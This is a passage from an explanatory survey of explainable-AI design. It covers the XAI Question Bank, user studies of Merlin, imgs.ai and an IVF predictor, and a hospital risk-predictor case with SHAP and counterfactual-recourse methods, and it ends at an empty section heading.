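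Lim has since taken a different approach, in which the model does more of the reasoning. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that diagnoses heart disease from recorded heart sounds. It checks how well the murmur expected from each of several possible diseases fits the recording, then draws the best match as the kind of diagram that doctors already use. Medical students preferred these diagrams to heat maps of the sound. The design saves doctors from having to interpret a technical chart, and in the paper's summary the user "simply acknowledges" the result. This is convenient when the model is right, but it gives up much of the independent checking that the intensive-care tool was meant to encourage.

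## The XAI Question Bank: from IBM products to a bird-identification app

Few product teams have time to review research in several fields before choosing explanations, as the designers of the intensive-care tool did. The XAI Question Bank is a quicker starting point, a list of about fifty questions users ask about AI systems that a team can go through for any product. Liao and colleagues compiled it at IBM, first from existing explanation techniques and then from interviews with the company's designers. Later studies of users suggest that the categories are mostly sound, but that designers may have misjudged some priorities and that users ask many practical questions the bank leaves out.

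### From techniques to questions

To find out how far existing techniques could answer users' questions, Liao and colleagues started with a published classification of post-hoc explanation methods. It separated methods that describe the whole model, methods that explain a single prediction, and methods that show how the output changes with the input. The researchers added explanation by example. They ignored differences that only data scientists would notice, such as whether a method works with every kind of model, but kept those that users would see, such as whether an answer takes the form of a rule, a tree or a list of weights.

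Liao and colleagues then matched these methods to questions. They took How, Why, Why not and What if directly from Lim and Dey's work, and could also use the methods to answer How to be that and How to still be this. They added Input, Output and Performance because a plain description of a system can also help users. Their Input category covers the data the model learned from, whereas in Lim and Dey's toolkit Input meant the current values behind one output.

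The table gives a question from each category, slightly reworded. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a phone app that has just labelled a photo of a marsh wren as a house wren.

| Category | A question from the bank | The same question about the wren |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the source of the data? | Where did the training photos come from? |
| Output | What does the output mean? | Is "house wren" a firm answer or the best of several guesses? |
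| Performance | What kind of mistake is the system likely to make? | Does the app often confuse small brown birds? |
| How | What features does the system consider? | Does the place where I took the photo count? |
| Why | Why does this case get this prediction? | Why a house wren? |
| Why not | Why is the prediction P instead of Q? | Why a house wren and not a marsh wren? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this case changed? | What would the answer be for a sharper photo? |
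| How to be that | How should this case change to get a different prediction? | What would the photo have to show to get "marsh wren"? |
| How to still be this | How much can change without changing the prediction? | How closely could I crop the photo and get the same answer? |

### What IBM's designers had heard

Liao and colleagues took the list to 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM. Together, the participants covered 16 products, according to *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), which later turned the question bank into a guide for matching questions to techniques. The products included tools for medical imaging, supply chains and stock planning. About two thirds of them described their data or algorithm to users, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions.

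In each interview, the designer first described a product and listed as many of its users' likely questions as possible. The designer then saw the bank as a set of cards to discuss and, if time allowed, rank. This order was sensible because a card can prompt someone to "remember" a question that no user ever asked, although Liao and colleagues also counted questions that came up later. To save time, they put Why and Why not on one card, and What if, How to be that and How to still be this on another, so the rankings cannot separate questions that shared a card.

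The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them (73%) fitted one of the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 because they applied only to a particular product, such as a request for the summary of an article. Without those 22, the categories cover 84% of the questions. The remaining 24 became a tenth group, Others, with four themes:

- **Change:** how the system will change over time, and how users can improve it.
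- **Follow-ups:** why the system uses, or does not use, a certain feature or certain data.
- **Terms:** what a technical word means.
- **Other people:** what results other users have had.

The 84% figure is generous, because a question counted as covered if it fitted a category, even when no card contained a similar question. For example, "What is the sample size?" counted under Input, although the original cards did not include it. The result shows that the categories are broad enough to sort most questions, but not that existing techniques can answer them.

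In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared 218 research papers on explaining language-processing software with the 43 questions in their version of the question bank. Eight questions needed no explanation technique, because someone who knows the system could write down the answer, such as where the data came from. The techniques could not answer another ten well, mostly questions about a system's limits, scope and usefulness. A team that thinks of explanation only as a technique to install could miss both kinds of question.

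### When people ask which question

The designers' accounts suggest that five things affect how likely a user is to ask a particular question: the user's motive, the moment of use, the type of data, the nature of the decision, and who the user is.

Motive matters because people often want an explanation so that they can act on it. One designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. The supply-chain manager needed an answer to Why, because the manager could do nothing about bad weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Doctors who used a system that extracted information from their notes wanted to know how it did this so that they could write notes it could process better.

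Questions about the training data and the output tend to come early, when people are deciding whether to use a system. Why questions come later, usually after a surprising result. People who work in quality control or have a background in AI or data analysis are more likely to ask How. Busy doctors are unlikely to read about the whole model, though one designer thought they would still want some confirmation of how it makes decisions. For lay users, Liao and colleagues expect the type of data (tables, text, images or video) to matter more than the algorithm.

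The stakes affect what a useful answer contains. A doctor will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. The doctor also needs to know which kind of error the system's developers chose to avoid.

Liao and colleagues recommend that teams use these factors as hints about where to look, and then ask their own users. They seem right not to turn the factors into rules. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and 20 interviews cannot show what people ask in each.

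### Accuracy, what-ifs and the missing contrast

Performance repeatedly came last when designers ranked the cards, which surprised Liao and colleagues. The designers explained that lay users find a figure such as 90% accuracy hard to interpret, that a system can do worse on a customer's data than it did in tests, and that users have to check the output whether accuracy is slightly higher or lower. Confidence scores for individual predictions were similarly unhelpful, because users couldn't tell from them what to do. The designers thought that information about performance should help users recognise a system's limits and judge whether it is good enough for a given task.

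Only three of the 170 questions were What if or How to be questions. Yet ten of the 43 questions in Shen and Huang's version of the bank belong to these categories, because Liao and colleagues included them based on the available techniques. The number of questions in a category is therefore a poor measure of demand. Demand may also grow when someone names the question, as it did in 2009, and several designers saw uses for such answers after reading the card. For instance, supply-chain managers could compare the costs of different plans, and chatbot users could learn how to rephrase a query that the chatbot had misunderstood.

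Designers also complained that the tools could answer Why but not Why not. When a result surprised users, they wanted to know why the one they expected had not occurred. Designers of text products said that highlighted keywords could not explain an error and could even make it more puzzling. Another designer had tried LIME, a feature-attribution technique, on sales forecasts for clothing. LIME could give a garment's boot cut as the reason for poor sales, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

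A feature attribution doesn't answer the designer's question. Suppose boot cut lowers the forecast by 20 sales compared with an average garment. Skinny cut might lower it by 30, so switching to it would reduce the forecast further. To answer her, the software has to run the model on the alternative she has in mind. Liao and colleagues, like Miller, suggest letting users specify that alternative themselves.

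Shen and Huang's survey supports the complaint. About 44% of the research on language software explained outputs by highlighting parts of the text, while only three of the 218 papers focused on counterfactual explanations. The survey ended in 2020, and Shen and Huang note that researchers had already begun to pay more attention to them.

### Asking the users of a bird app

The main objection to the bank is that designers spoke for users. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that all the designers worked for one company, mostly on tools for high-stakes decisions. Designers hear from users who complain or take part in research, but not from those who quietly stop using the product. Designers also have their own interests. Some were reluctant to show accuracy figures because these might put users off, which may partly explain why Performance ranked so low.

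In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) put the bank's questions directly to 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it every day. All but one used the app at least once a week.

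Each interview lasted about an hour and had three parts. Participants first described how they used Merlin. They then answered open questions about what they wanted to know and completed a survey covering the bank's nine categories and a new one, Transparency. For each survey question, they marked whether they knew the answer and whether they were curious to know more. Finally, they commented on four kinds of explanation that the researchers had mocked up.

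For every question in the survey, most or all participants said that they knew the answer or were curious about it, so the results did not distinguish the questions from one another. Because ticking a box is easy, Kim and colleagues also asked how much effort participants would make to find out the answers. Ten of the 20 would not make much effort. One participant said, "No, I don't want to ruin the mystique."

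Curiosity varied only loosely with AI expertise. Three of the five people with a strong AI background were willing to contact the developers or experiment with the data, while the other two were among the ten who would make little effort. Three people with less AI knowledge were very curious because they loved birds. They wondered, for example, how the app handles mockingbirds, which imitate other species. But one of these three was uninterested in how the app judges a particular photo, and said that questions such as Why and What if would never have come to mind. The study can show that people's needs differ, but its groups are too small to show how strongly those needs depend on expertise.

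All 20 participants wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app, including what it was good and bad at. Eight asked to see how confident it was in an answer. One wanted the app to mark which part of the recording belonged to which species when several birds were singing at once. The participants made these requests before seeing any of the mock-ups.

Some participants had already tested the app's limits by playing it other animals' sounds or their own bird impressions, shortening a recording, or removing the location, and watching how the answer changed. They were asking What if questions without having to put them into words. The Titanic chatbot's users did something similar when they entered a second passenger to compare predictions. A count based on what users say, such as the three questions at IBM, will miss questions that people can answer by trying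 things out.

Merlin's users also valued confidence scores more than IBM's designers expected. One said they could not judge how correct an answer was without a percentage, while another would have been satisfied with a plain warning that it might not be an exact match. The task may partly explain the difference. A birdwatcher who sees low confidence can look again or take another photo, whereas some IBM users could not tell from a score whether the system would do what they wanted. This is a reason to ask what users could do with a score before leaving it out.

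### Which explanations birdwatchers preferred

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they drew the explanations themselves. They used three of the app's real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that experienced birders might also make, and one was a mistake that people would not make. Each identification came with all four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What it showed | What people liked | What they disliked |
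|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Coloured regions of the photo that counted towards the answer | Quick to take in; could reveal a mistake | Often covered the whole bird; did not say why a region mattered |
| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | Easy to understand; people could compare for themselves | Did not show which features mattered |
| Concepts | Named features, such as a long beak, with scores for and against | Similar to the way birders teach | Features too general; numbers confusing |
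| Prototypes | Boxes on the photo, each matched to part of a training photo | Visual, and similar to how birders reason | Cluttered on a small screen; some parts, such as feet, of little interest |

Fourteen people liked prototypes best. Kim and colleagues suggest combining them with concepts, so that a user who taps a box sees a short description such as "white stripes across the folded wing". They also suggest asking birders to help choose the parts, because some parts, such as feet, hardly ever distinguish one species from another.

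Even the less popular heatmap could be useful. When Merlin mistook a marsh wren for a house wren, one participant saw that the heatmap did not highlight the features that separate the two species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. In effect, the participant used an explanation designed for Why to answer Why not, but only because they already knew what to look for. A beginner would need the app to point out the eyebrow.

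Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and seven mentioned using them to decide when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give the app better photos or recordings. For them, the useful answer to "How to be that" is advice about the photo, such as taking it from the side or in better light, because they can't change the bird. Three people with a strong AI background also saw explanations as a way to give the developers more precise corrections.

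These are preferences and intentions, not measured benefits. The mock-ups were probably tidier than explanations computed from a real model. They also can't show whether an explanation that resembles a birder's reasoning would accurately describe how the app identifies birds. Two participants who knew the field raised this problem. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would mislead people who were trying to learn, which is a serious concern because learning is the most popular use. Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason to build and test prototype explanations, but a team should check what people learn from explanations of wrong identifications.

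The results may not carry over to other kinds of application. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a related study of trust in Merlin, describes the app as generally low-stakes, with expertise that most people lack. Birdwatchers can therefore learn from it. People who unlock a phone with face recognition can already recognise faces, so they probably just want to know how to hold the phone.

### Questions from art historians and IVF patients

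Researchers often cited the bank, but few had tested it on what users say while they work. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, recorded 12 art historians who thought aloud while using imgs.ai, a search engine that finds visually similar images in museum collections. Each spent about 25 minutes on a search from their own research. The researchers did not encourage them to ask for explanations, so the questions arose from the work.

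Three researchers then matched the transcripts to the bank, which by their count had 49 questions. They found repeated needs that none of the 49 covered, and wrote 11 new questions about:

- **The interface:** what the system can do, and what a particular control does.
- **Settings:** how a setting affects the results, and what the system would predict with a different value.
- **Results:** where an item comes from, what range of items the system can return, how many there are, and why some appear before the user has done anything.
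- **Background:** how updates have affected the system, whether it learns from this user's actions, and who is responsible for it.

Many of these questions suit a search engine with adjustable settings better than a system that makes one decision. A historian who finds a painting needs to know which museum holds it, but that question has no close equivalent for a patient's risk score. However, Sipos and colleagues discarded questions they considered relevant only to imgs.ai, and the questions about who is responsible and whether the system learns from its users clearly apply more widely.

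Whether questions about the interface belong in the bank is more debatable. Liao and colleagues left out general usability, partly because the existing guidelines on it did not say how to provide the information. Sipos and colleagues reply that users can need information even if nobody yet knows how to provide it. They seem right for design work, because a user who gets an odd result may not know whether the model caused it or they misunderstood a button. A researcher who counts questions should still count those about the interface separately from those about the model, or confusion about a screen will look like demand for explanations of the model.

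Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and had to meet after each round of coding to agree on the matches, so they wrote a definition for every question. A team that uses the bank to count its users' questions needs similar definitions, because two people could otherwise reach different totals from the same interviews. At IBM, one researcher did the coding in discussion with the others, so the split between 124 covered and 46 uncovered questions is also approximate.

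Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, applied the bank to a much higher-stakes system, a public website that estimates a woman's chance of having a baby over six cycles of fertility treatment. Its model was trained on the records of 113,873 women treated in the UK between 1999 and 2008. They analysed comments that 22 patients had left on the site, then surveyed 11 people with experience of the treatment and interviewed four of them.

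Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the site had ignored something that patients knew about themselves. One patient had severe endometriosis, a condition that can reduce fertility, and assumed that her real chances were lower than the site's estimate. The training data included endometriosis, but the developers left it out of the model because it had not helped to predict births, which the site did not tell her. Another patient was in a lesbian relationship and had gone straight to treatment, so the site's question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for her.

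The bank already had a question about why a system does or does not use a feature, though Sivaprasad and colleagues treat this as a gap. It was listed only among the follow-ups in the Others category. The patients asked it first, which suggests that a design team should move it to the front when users know a lot about their own case.

The usual techniques cannot answer it. A feature attribution has no score for endometriosis, and a What if calculator has no field for it, because the model never receives this information. Someone has to write the answer, and Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons:

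| Why the model does not account for something | What the patient could conclude |
|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it made no difference | The estimate still applies |
| Earlier research had shown that it was not important | The estimate still applies |
| It matters, but the data include too few such patients | The estimate may be wrong for this patient |
| Nobody considered it when they built the model | Nobody knows how far the estimate applies |

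The right-hand column is an interpretation of these reasons, but it shows why a general note that the site "does not consider all factors" would not be enough. The patient with endometriosis might have trusted the estimate if she had known the developers had tested the condition.

The survey also helps explain why Performance ranked so low at IBM. Only one participant mentioned the model's accuracy without prompting, but eight of the 11 chose questions about performance or data from a list. Nobody asked directly how the model reasoned, but six picked that question when they saw it. People who worry whether a prediction applies to them may ask about their own condition rather than accuracy, and a designer who only listens for the word "accuracy" will conclude that users don't care about it. The sample is very small, though, and a list may overstate demand, as the ratings probably did in 2009.

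### The bank in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to extend the bank for particular users. *Information That Matters* (2024) presents an XAI Novice Question Bank for people who know little about AI, with an asterisk beside each question from the original bank. According to the University of Vienna's *New Publication! Presenting the XAI Novice Question Bank*, the novice bank comes from interviews in which people did tasks, asked about employment-prediction and health-monitoring systems, and received explanations. Questions about the training data and likely mistakes appear in both banks, so at least these questions do not depend on designers' memories.

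Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, go much further, with 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. The questions cover the whole process of building a model, including how analysts set up the work and checked its quality. They could have helped with the IVF site, where the patients' main question was about a choice the developers made long before any prediction. But Paterakis and colleagues rely largely on the literature and their own project experience, and 112 questions are too many to put to a user in one interview, so the list is better suited to checking whether a team has forgotten something.

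Researchers also use the bank as a source of test questions. In the *SimXAI* (2026) experiment, people used conversational agents to answer questions about data, individual predictions and counterfactuals, chosen from several of the bank's categories. Because the researchers set the questions, the experiment tests whether people can find an answer with a given system, but not whether they would have wanted that answer.

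For design teams, the most direct current version is a card deck. Bryan-Kinns (2026), in *Explainable AI Design Cards*, names the 2020 bank as one of three sources. The deck leads a team through four steps:

1. Find out who the users are and what they need AI for.
2. Find out what they need explained.
3. Choose a strategy for each need, such as explaining one outcome or the whole model, during use or afterwards.
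4. Choose a form for the interface, such as a heatmap, a set of rules or a contrast with another case.

The cards for the second step address their questions directly to the user, which partly meets the objection that designers speak for users. They cover how the AI works, how well it performs and how it uses data, and each group of questions begins "What and why do you want to know about…". Asking for the reason is useful because the answers at IBM depended so much on motive. Some of the warnings in the fourth step also match what Merlin's users said, for instance that the colours of a heatmap can be unintuitive and that examples don't explain why.

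However, the second step largely omits the bank's counterfactual questions. The *Explainable AI (XAI) Design Cards* include five questions about performance, the category that IBM's designers ranked last, but no explicit Why not, What if or How to be that questions. Contrastive explanation appears only in the fourth step, as a possible form of answer. One card lets users say which questions the AI needs to answer, but few people think of a What if question without help. A team can fix this by writing a card for each of the three missing questions, adapted to its own product. A card for Merlin might read "What would you change about your photo to get a better answer?"

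## A hospital risk predictor designed from clinicians' questions

A team that knows its users' questions still has to choose a technique for answering each one and design a screen to show the output. In a 2021 paper, Liao and colleagues propose a question-driven process for doing this. They describe only one case in full, a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital admission. The process helped the team find out what clinicians wanted to know and exposed a serious flaw in the first design. It did less to distinguish the question of how to lower the model's prediction from the similar-sounding question of how to lower the patient's risk.

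The process has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they want to know about the system, and why.
2. Designers group the questions, decide which groups matter most, and turn the reasons into requirements.
3. Designers and engineers choose a technique for each group.
4. The team builds a design, checks it against the requirements and improves it.

Twenty-one designers, researchers and data scientists helped to develop the process or commented on it. They all worked for the same large technology company, and Liao and colleagues warn that the process may not suit other organisations.

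### Asking for questions, and for the reasons behind them

In 2020, a team at the company was working with a large hospital on the risk predictor. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes events in order. The team trained it mainly on insurance claims from Medicare, the US public programme that covers mostly older people. Doctors and nurses would use its predictions to find patients who needed closer attention.

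The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, five from the hospital and four from the company, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The first half of each interview covered how participants currently judged a patient's risk and how an AI system might help. This gave them a concrete task to think about before the interviewers asked for questions with three prompts:

- "Imagine using such an AI system, what do you want to understand about it?"
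- What should it answer "when you look at its risk prediction for a patient"?
- What else should it answer "for you to trust or feel comfortable using it"?

The interviewers then asked, "Why would you be interested in asking these questions?" They also asked what a good answer would be. These follow-ups matter because a clinician who asks why a patient is at high risk may want to treat the cause or doubt the prediction.

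The interviews produced 54 questions and 37 comments on the reasons for them. Participants asked between three and twelve questions each. The one who asked twelve worked at the company and knew AI systems well. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what had worked for similar patients, why the developers had chosen this model, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. Because she contributed more than a fifth of all the questions, a team that counts how many people raised each type of question, rather than the questions themselves, is less likely to design mainly for one expert.

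According to Liao and colleagues, a team that can't interview many users can use the question bank as a checklist. If the product is very new, the team can show people a scenario or rough prototype first.

### Four kinds of question and five requirements

The team sorted the questions using the question bank's categories. All nine participants asked Why, and six asked How to be that, which here meant how to get a lower risk. Five asked about the training data, mostly because they worried that it might not resemble their own patients. Four asked about performance. They wanted to know which patients the system might get wrong, and none mentioned a standard measure such as accuracy.

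From the comments, the team drew five requirements. The design should help clinicians to:

- discover things about a patient that are not obvious;
- find the most practical next step in the patient's care;
- decide whether a patient needs more of their time;
- judge whether a particular prediction is reliable;
- feel more confident about using the system.

The same question can reflect different requirements. People asked Why for any of the first four reasons, so a Why chart that meets the first requirement might not meet the second. The last two requirements can also conflict, because an explanation that shows that a prediction is unreliable should lower the clinician's confidence.

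The team had to do some interpretation to sort the questions, because clinicians asked about patients and the categories describe models. The participant with twelve questions asked whether she could make "some kind of adjustment or accommodation" in a patient's care. The team classed this as "How to be that", which normally means finding an input that gets a different prediction. But she was asking about treatment, and a model that predicts admissions may not provide a good answer.

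### The guide from questions to techniques

For the third step, Liao and colleagues provide a guide that designers and engineers can read together. Designers can look up what an answer would contain, and engineers can look up software that produces it. This is a shortened version of the guide.

| Question | What to show | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How (in general) | The main features, rules or a small tree that approximates the model | Global feature importance, rule lists, approximating trees |
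| Why | The features behind this prediction, a rule that guarantees it, or similar cases | LIME, SHAP, Anchors |
| Why not | The changes needed for the other prediction, or typical cases that received it | Contrastive Explanation Method, prototypes |
| How to be that | Features whose change would alter the prediction, or similar cases with another outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method, counterfactual search |
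| How to still be this | Ranges or rules that keep the prediction the same | Contrastive Explanation Method, Anchors |
| What if | The prediction for a changed input | Partial dependence plots, the What-If Tool |
| Performance | Accuracy, uncertainty, strengths and limits | Standard measures, model cards |
| Data | Source, size, coverage and possible biases | Datasheets, FactSheets |
| Output | What the output covers and how to use it | Model cards, FactSheets |

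Anchors are rules that are enough to determine a prediction. Model cards, datasheets and FactSheets are standard documents that people have to write.

In a set of slides, Liao and colleagues distinguish a user's question from the method of answering it and the algorithm that carries out the method. For example, the question "Why is this husky classified as wolf?" can be answered by showing how much each part of the picture contributed, and either LIME or SHAP can calculate those contributions. Designers can therefore choose a method while engineers are still comparing algorithms.

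The hospital team chose feature importance to answer "Why" questions and the Contrastive Explanation Method to answer "How to be that" questions. For questions about data, the team described the source and size of the training data, the patients' demographics, and which common kinds of data were missing. For questions about performance, it showed each prediction's uncertainty. The engineers could have described the model's limits in general terms, but they doubted such descriptions would be reliable or useful.

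The performance answer fits the question poorly because clinicians had asked which groups of patients the model handled badly, and an uncertainty range for one patient does not tell them. A model can also report low uncertainty and still be wrong about a kind of patient that is rare in its training data. Separate error rates for the conditions clinicians had named would have answered the question better, provided the hospital had enough cases to calculate them.

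### Splitting a prediction into contributions

The guide lists SHAP for Why questions, but the team reused feature-importance code from an earlier project. SHAP is among the best-known feature-importance techniques. One data scientist told Liao and colleagues that when people discuss explainable AI, "everyone talks about" LIME and SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP with a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The contribution of feature i is:

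φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the expected prediction for someone when we know only their features in S. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the prediction when we also learn feature i.

An invented model with two features shows why the formula needs so many sets. The average predicted risk is 10% for all patients, 20% for those with lung disease, 14% for smokers and 34% for smokers with lung disease. If we learn about the lung disease first, lung disease adds 10 points and smoking then adds 14. If we learn about smoking first, smoking adds 4 points and lung disease then adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, so lung disease contributes 15 points and smoking 9. Adding these to the average of 10% gives the prediction of 34%.

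The contributions always add up to the prediction in this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive method that has this property, gives missing features no credit, and never lowers a feature's contribution when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. Each added feature doubles the number of sets, so software usually has to estimate the values.

The formula becomes much simpler for a linear model with independent features, where each contribution is:

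φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight the model gives to feature i, and xᵢ is the patient's value. Suppose another invented model predicts the risk of an unplanned admission as follows:

risk (%) = 6 + 5 × (emergency visits last year) + 8 (if the patient smokes) + 4 (if the patient has had no pneumonia vaccine)

One patient made three emergency visits, smokes and is unvaccinated, so the predicted risk is 33%. The average patient made one visit, a quarter of patients smoke, and half are unvaccinated, so the average prediction is 15%. The visits contribute 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 percentage points, smoking contributes 8 × (1 − 0.25) = 6, and the missing vaccine contributes 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.

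If the patient stopped smoking, the prediction would drop by 8 points, not the 6 shown by the bar for smoking. The two numbers differ because SHAP compares the patient with an average that already includes some smokers, while stopping would make the patient a non-smoker. The bar correctly answers Why, but a clinician could easily read it as the answer to What if.

### Searching for a different prediction

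Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk is 25% or more. To answer the question "How to be that?", the software searches for the smallest change that would remove a patient's flag. To compare changes, it divides the change in the number of emergency visits by 2, the typical variation, so one visit counts as 0.5. Each yes-or-no change counts as 1.

| Change for this patient | Predicted risk | Size of change |
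|---|---|---|
| One fewer emergency visit | 28% | 0.5 |
| Two fewer emergency visits | 23% | 1.0 |
| Stop smoking | 25% | 1.0 |
| Get vaccinated | 29% | 1.0 |
| One fewer visit and get vaccinated | 24% | 1.5 |
| Stop smoking and get vaccinated | 21% | 2.0 |

The smallest change that would alter the prediction is two fewer emergency visits. This counterfactual explanation is correct, but the visits took place last year and nobody can undo them.

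*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Contrastive Explanation Method, which carries out a related search on neural networks. The method is designed to find features whose presence is enough for the current output, called pertinent positives, and features whose absence is necessary for it, called pertinent negatives. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will probably diagnose flu if the patient has no chills and brings up no phlegm. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing chills and phlegm are pertinent negatives.

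To find pertinent negatives for an input x, the method looks for the addition δ that minimises:

c × L(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

L(δ) = max{ score of the current class − highest score of any other class, −κ }

L uses the scores for the changed input x + δ. Suppose the model first gives "high risk" a score of 0.7 and "low risk" 0.3, so L starts at 0.4. If a change moves the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, the difference becomes −0.2. With κ set to 0.1, L cannot fall below −0.1, so pushing the scores further apart does not lower it.

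The next two terms keep the change small. The first favours altering few features, and the second penalises large alterations. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so this term steers the search away from implausible patients. The weights c, β and γ set the balance between the terms. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder for a set of company invoices, where almost any combination of values made sense.

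For pertinent positives, the search keeps only part of the input and reverses the two scores in L, so that the part alone must produce the current class. The guide therefore lists the method under both "How to still be this" and "How to be that".

The original method can only add features when it looks for a different class, but the hospital prototype listed risk factors to eliminate. The hospital model also predicted a level of risk rather than a class. The team must have adapted the method, but Liao and colleagues describe only one of the changes, which the team made after the first design failed.

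### A list of things nobody could change

The first design listed the features whose change would lower a patient's predicted risk the most, and by how much. The list in the published example, which used an invented patient, included emergency department visits and a mood disorder. The team found two faults when they checked the design against the second requirement, which was to help clinicians find the most practical next step. The list included things nobody could change, such as demographic factors and medical history. It also showed clinicians what to change but not how to change it.

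In the interviews, one participant had come close to predicting the first fault. She wanted suggestions that were plausible and affordable, and said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The team had this comment because the interviewers had asked what a good answer would be. This is good evidence for asking about reasons, since the question "How can I reduce this patient's risk?" alone would not have revealed the problem.

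The team fixed the two faults separately. Engineers added a constraint that stopped the method from suggesting features they considered unchangeable. Data scientists and designers then listed the features the method suggested most often, and medical experts helped link them to outside resources where possible. For pneumonia risk, the new screen offered information about the vaccine and a link to order it. For smoking, it offered advice on quitting and links to support programmes.

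Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish constraints of this kind from those that keep a result realistic. A change is feasible if someone can make it, and a result is plausible if such a person could exist. The search then has this form:

minimise cost(δ), subject to: f(x + δ) gives the desired output, x + δ is plausible, and δ is feasible

For the invented patient, a feasibility constraint removes every option that changes last year's emergency visits. The only remaining option that brings the risk below 25% is to stop smoking and get vaccinated. This is twice as large a change as the first answer, but the patient can make it.

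Sometimes no feasible change would remove the flag. A patient with four emergency visits, for example, would have a predicted risk of 26% even if they were vaccinated and did not smoke. An empty list on the screen might suggest that nothing could help such a patient, but it means only that the search found no change to the model's few changeable features that would remove the flag.

Deciding which features count as changeable also requires medical judgement. Depression, for example, is part of a patient's medical history, but doctors can treat it. A rule that excluded all medical history would hide this useful information, so experts need to review the features one by one.

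Designers later showed the prototype to the same participants and passed on their feedback. Liao and colleagues did not publish the final system or the last round of user research, because both were proprietary, and they report no patient outcomes. The case therefore shows that the process can catch a bad design early, but not whether clinicians made better decisions with the improved design or whether fewer patients went to hospital.

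### Lowering the prediction without lowering the risk

Even a change that a patient can make may lower the real risk less than it lowers the prediction, or not at all. The model learned which features occur together with admissions, and those features may not cause admissions. In the invented model, a missing vaccine adds 4 points to the prediction. Perhaps vaccinated patients are admitted less often mostly because they see a doctor regularly, and the vaccine itself lowers the risk by only 1 point. Vaccinating the patient would then lower the prediction from 33% to 29%, but the real risk only from 33% to 32%.

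The advice could be harmful when it concerns emergency visits, because a clinic could lower next year's predictions by discouraging patients from going to the emergency department. Each avoided visit would take 5 points off the score, but patients who needed urgent care would go without it. A lower score alone doesn't help a patient, whereas a refused loan applicant benefits when the output changes.

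Research on algorithmic recourse, which means giving people actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision, has tackled this in two stages. Karimi and colleagues first dealt with how one feature affects another. In their example, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. An ordinary counterfactual search might suggest a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

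Side effects can also cancel the benefit, as they did for the loan applicant who had to borrow for a car to reach a better-paid job. In the hospital they might help, since stopping smoking could also prevent some future emergency visits. A search that treats smoking and emergency visits as unrelated would leave out this effect.

These corrections still aim at the model's output. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, aim at the real outcome instead. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. Cough drops could hide a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction, but the visitor would be just as infectious. Vaccination could lower the actual risk. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome likely enough:

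minimise cost(a), subject to: P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 is the good outcome, x describes the person before the action, and γ is the probability the designer wants to reach. do(a) means that someone carries out the action, which differs from observing the feature just as giving a patient a vaccine differs from noticing that the patient has had one.

König and colleagues tested the method on four artificial or partly artificial data sets in which they knew the true causes. In the three where people could benefit from fooling the model, ordinary counterfactuals and the earlier causal method hardly ever improved the real outcome. For example, both recommended that applicants for a programming job change only their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as by adding more contributions. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes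 more effort but leaves the applicant better qualified.

The new method's advice was also much more likely to still work when the researchers trained a second model on the same data. That model often rejected people who had followed the other methods' advice. This matters in practice because organisations regularly retrain their models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes the same distinction between the methods, noting that the older two may recommend acting on effects of the outcome, while the improvement-focused method recommends acting only on causes.

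### What a hospital could do about it

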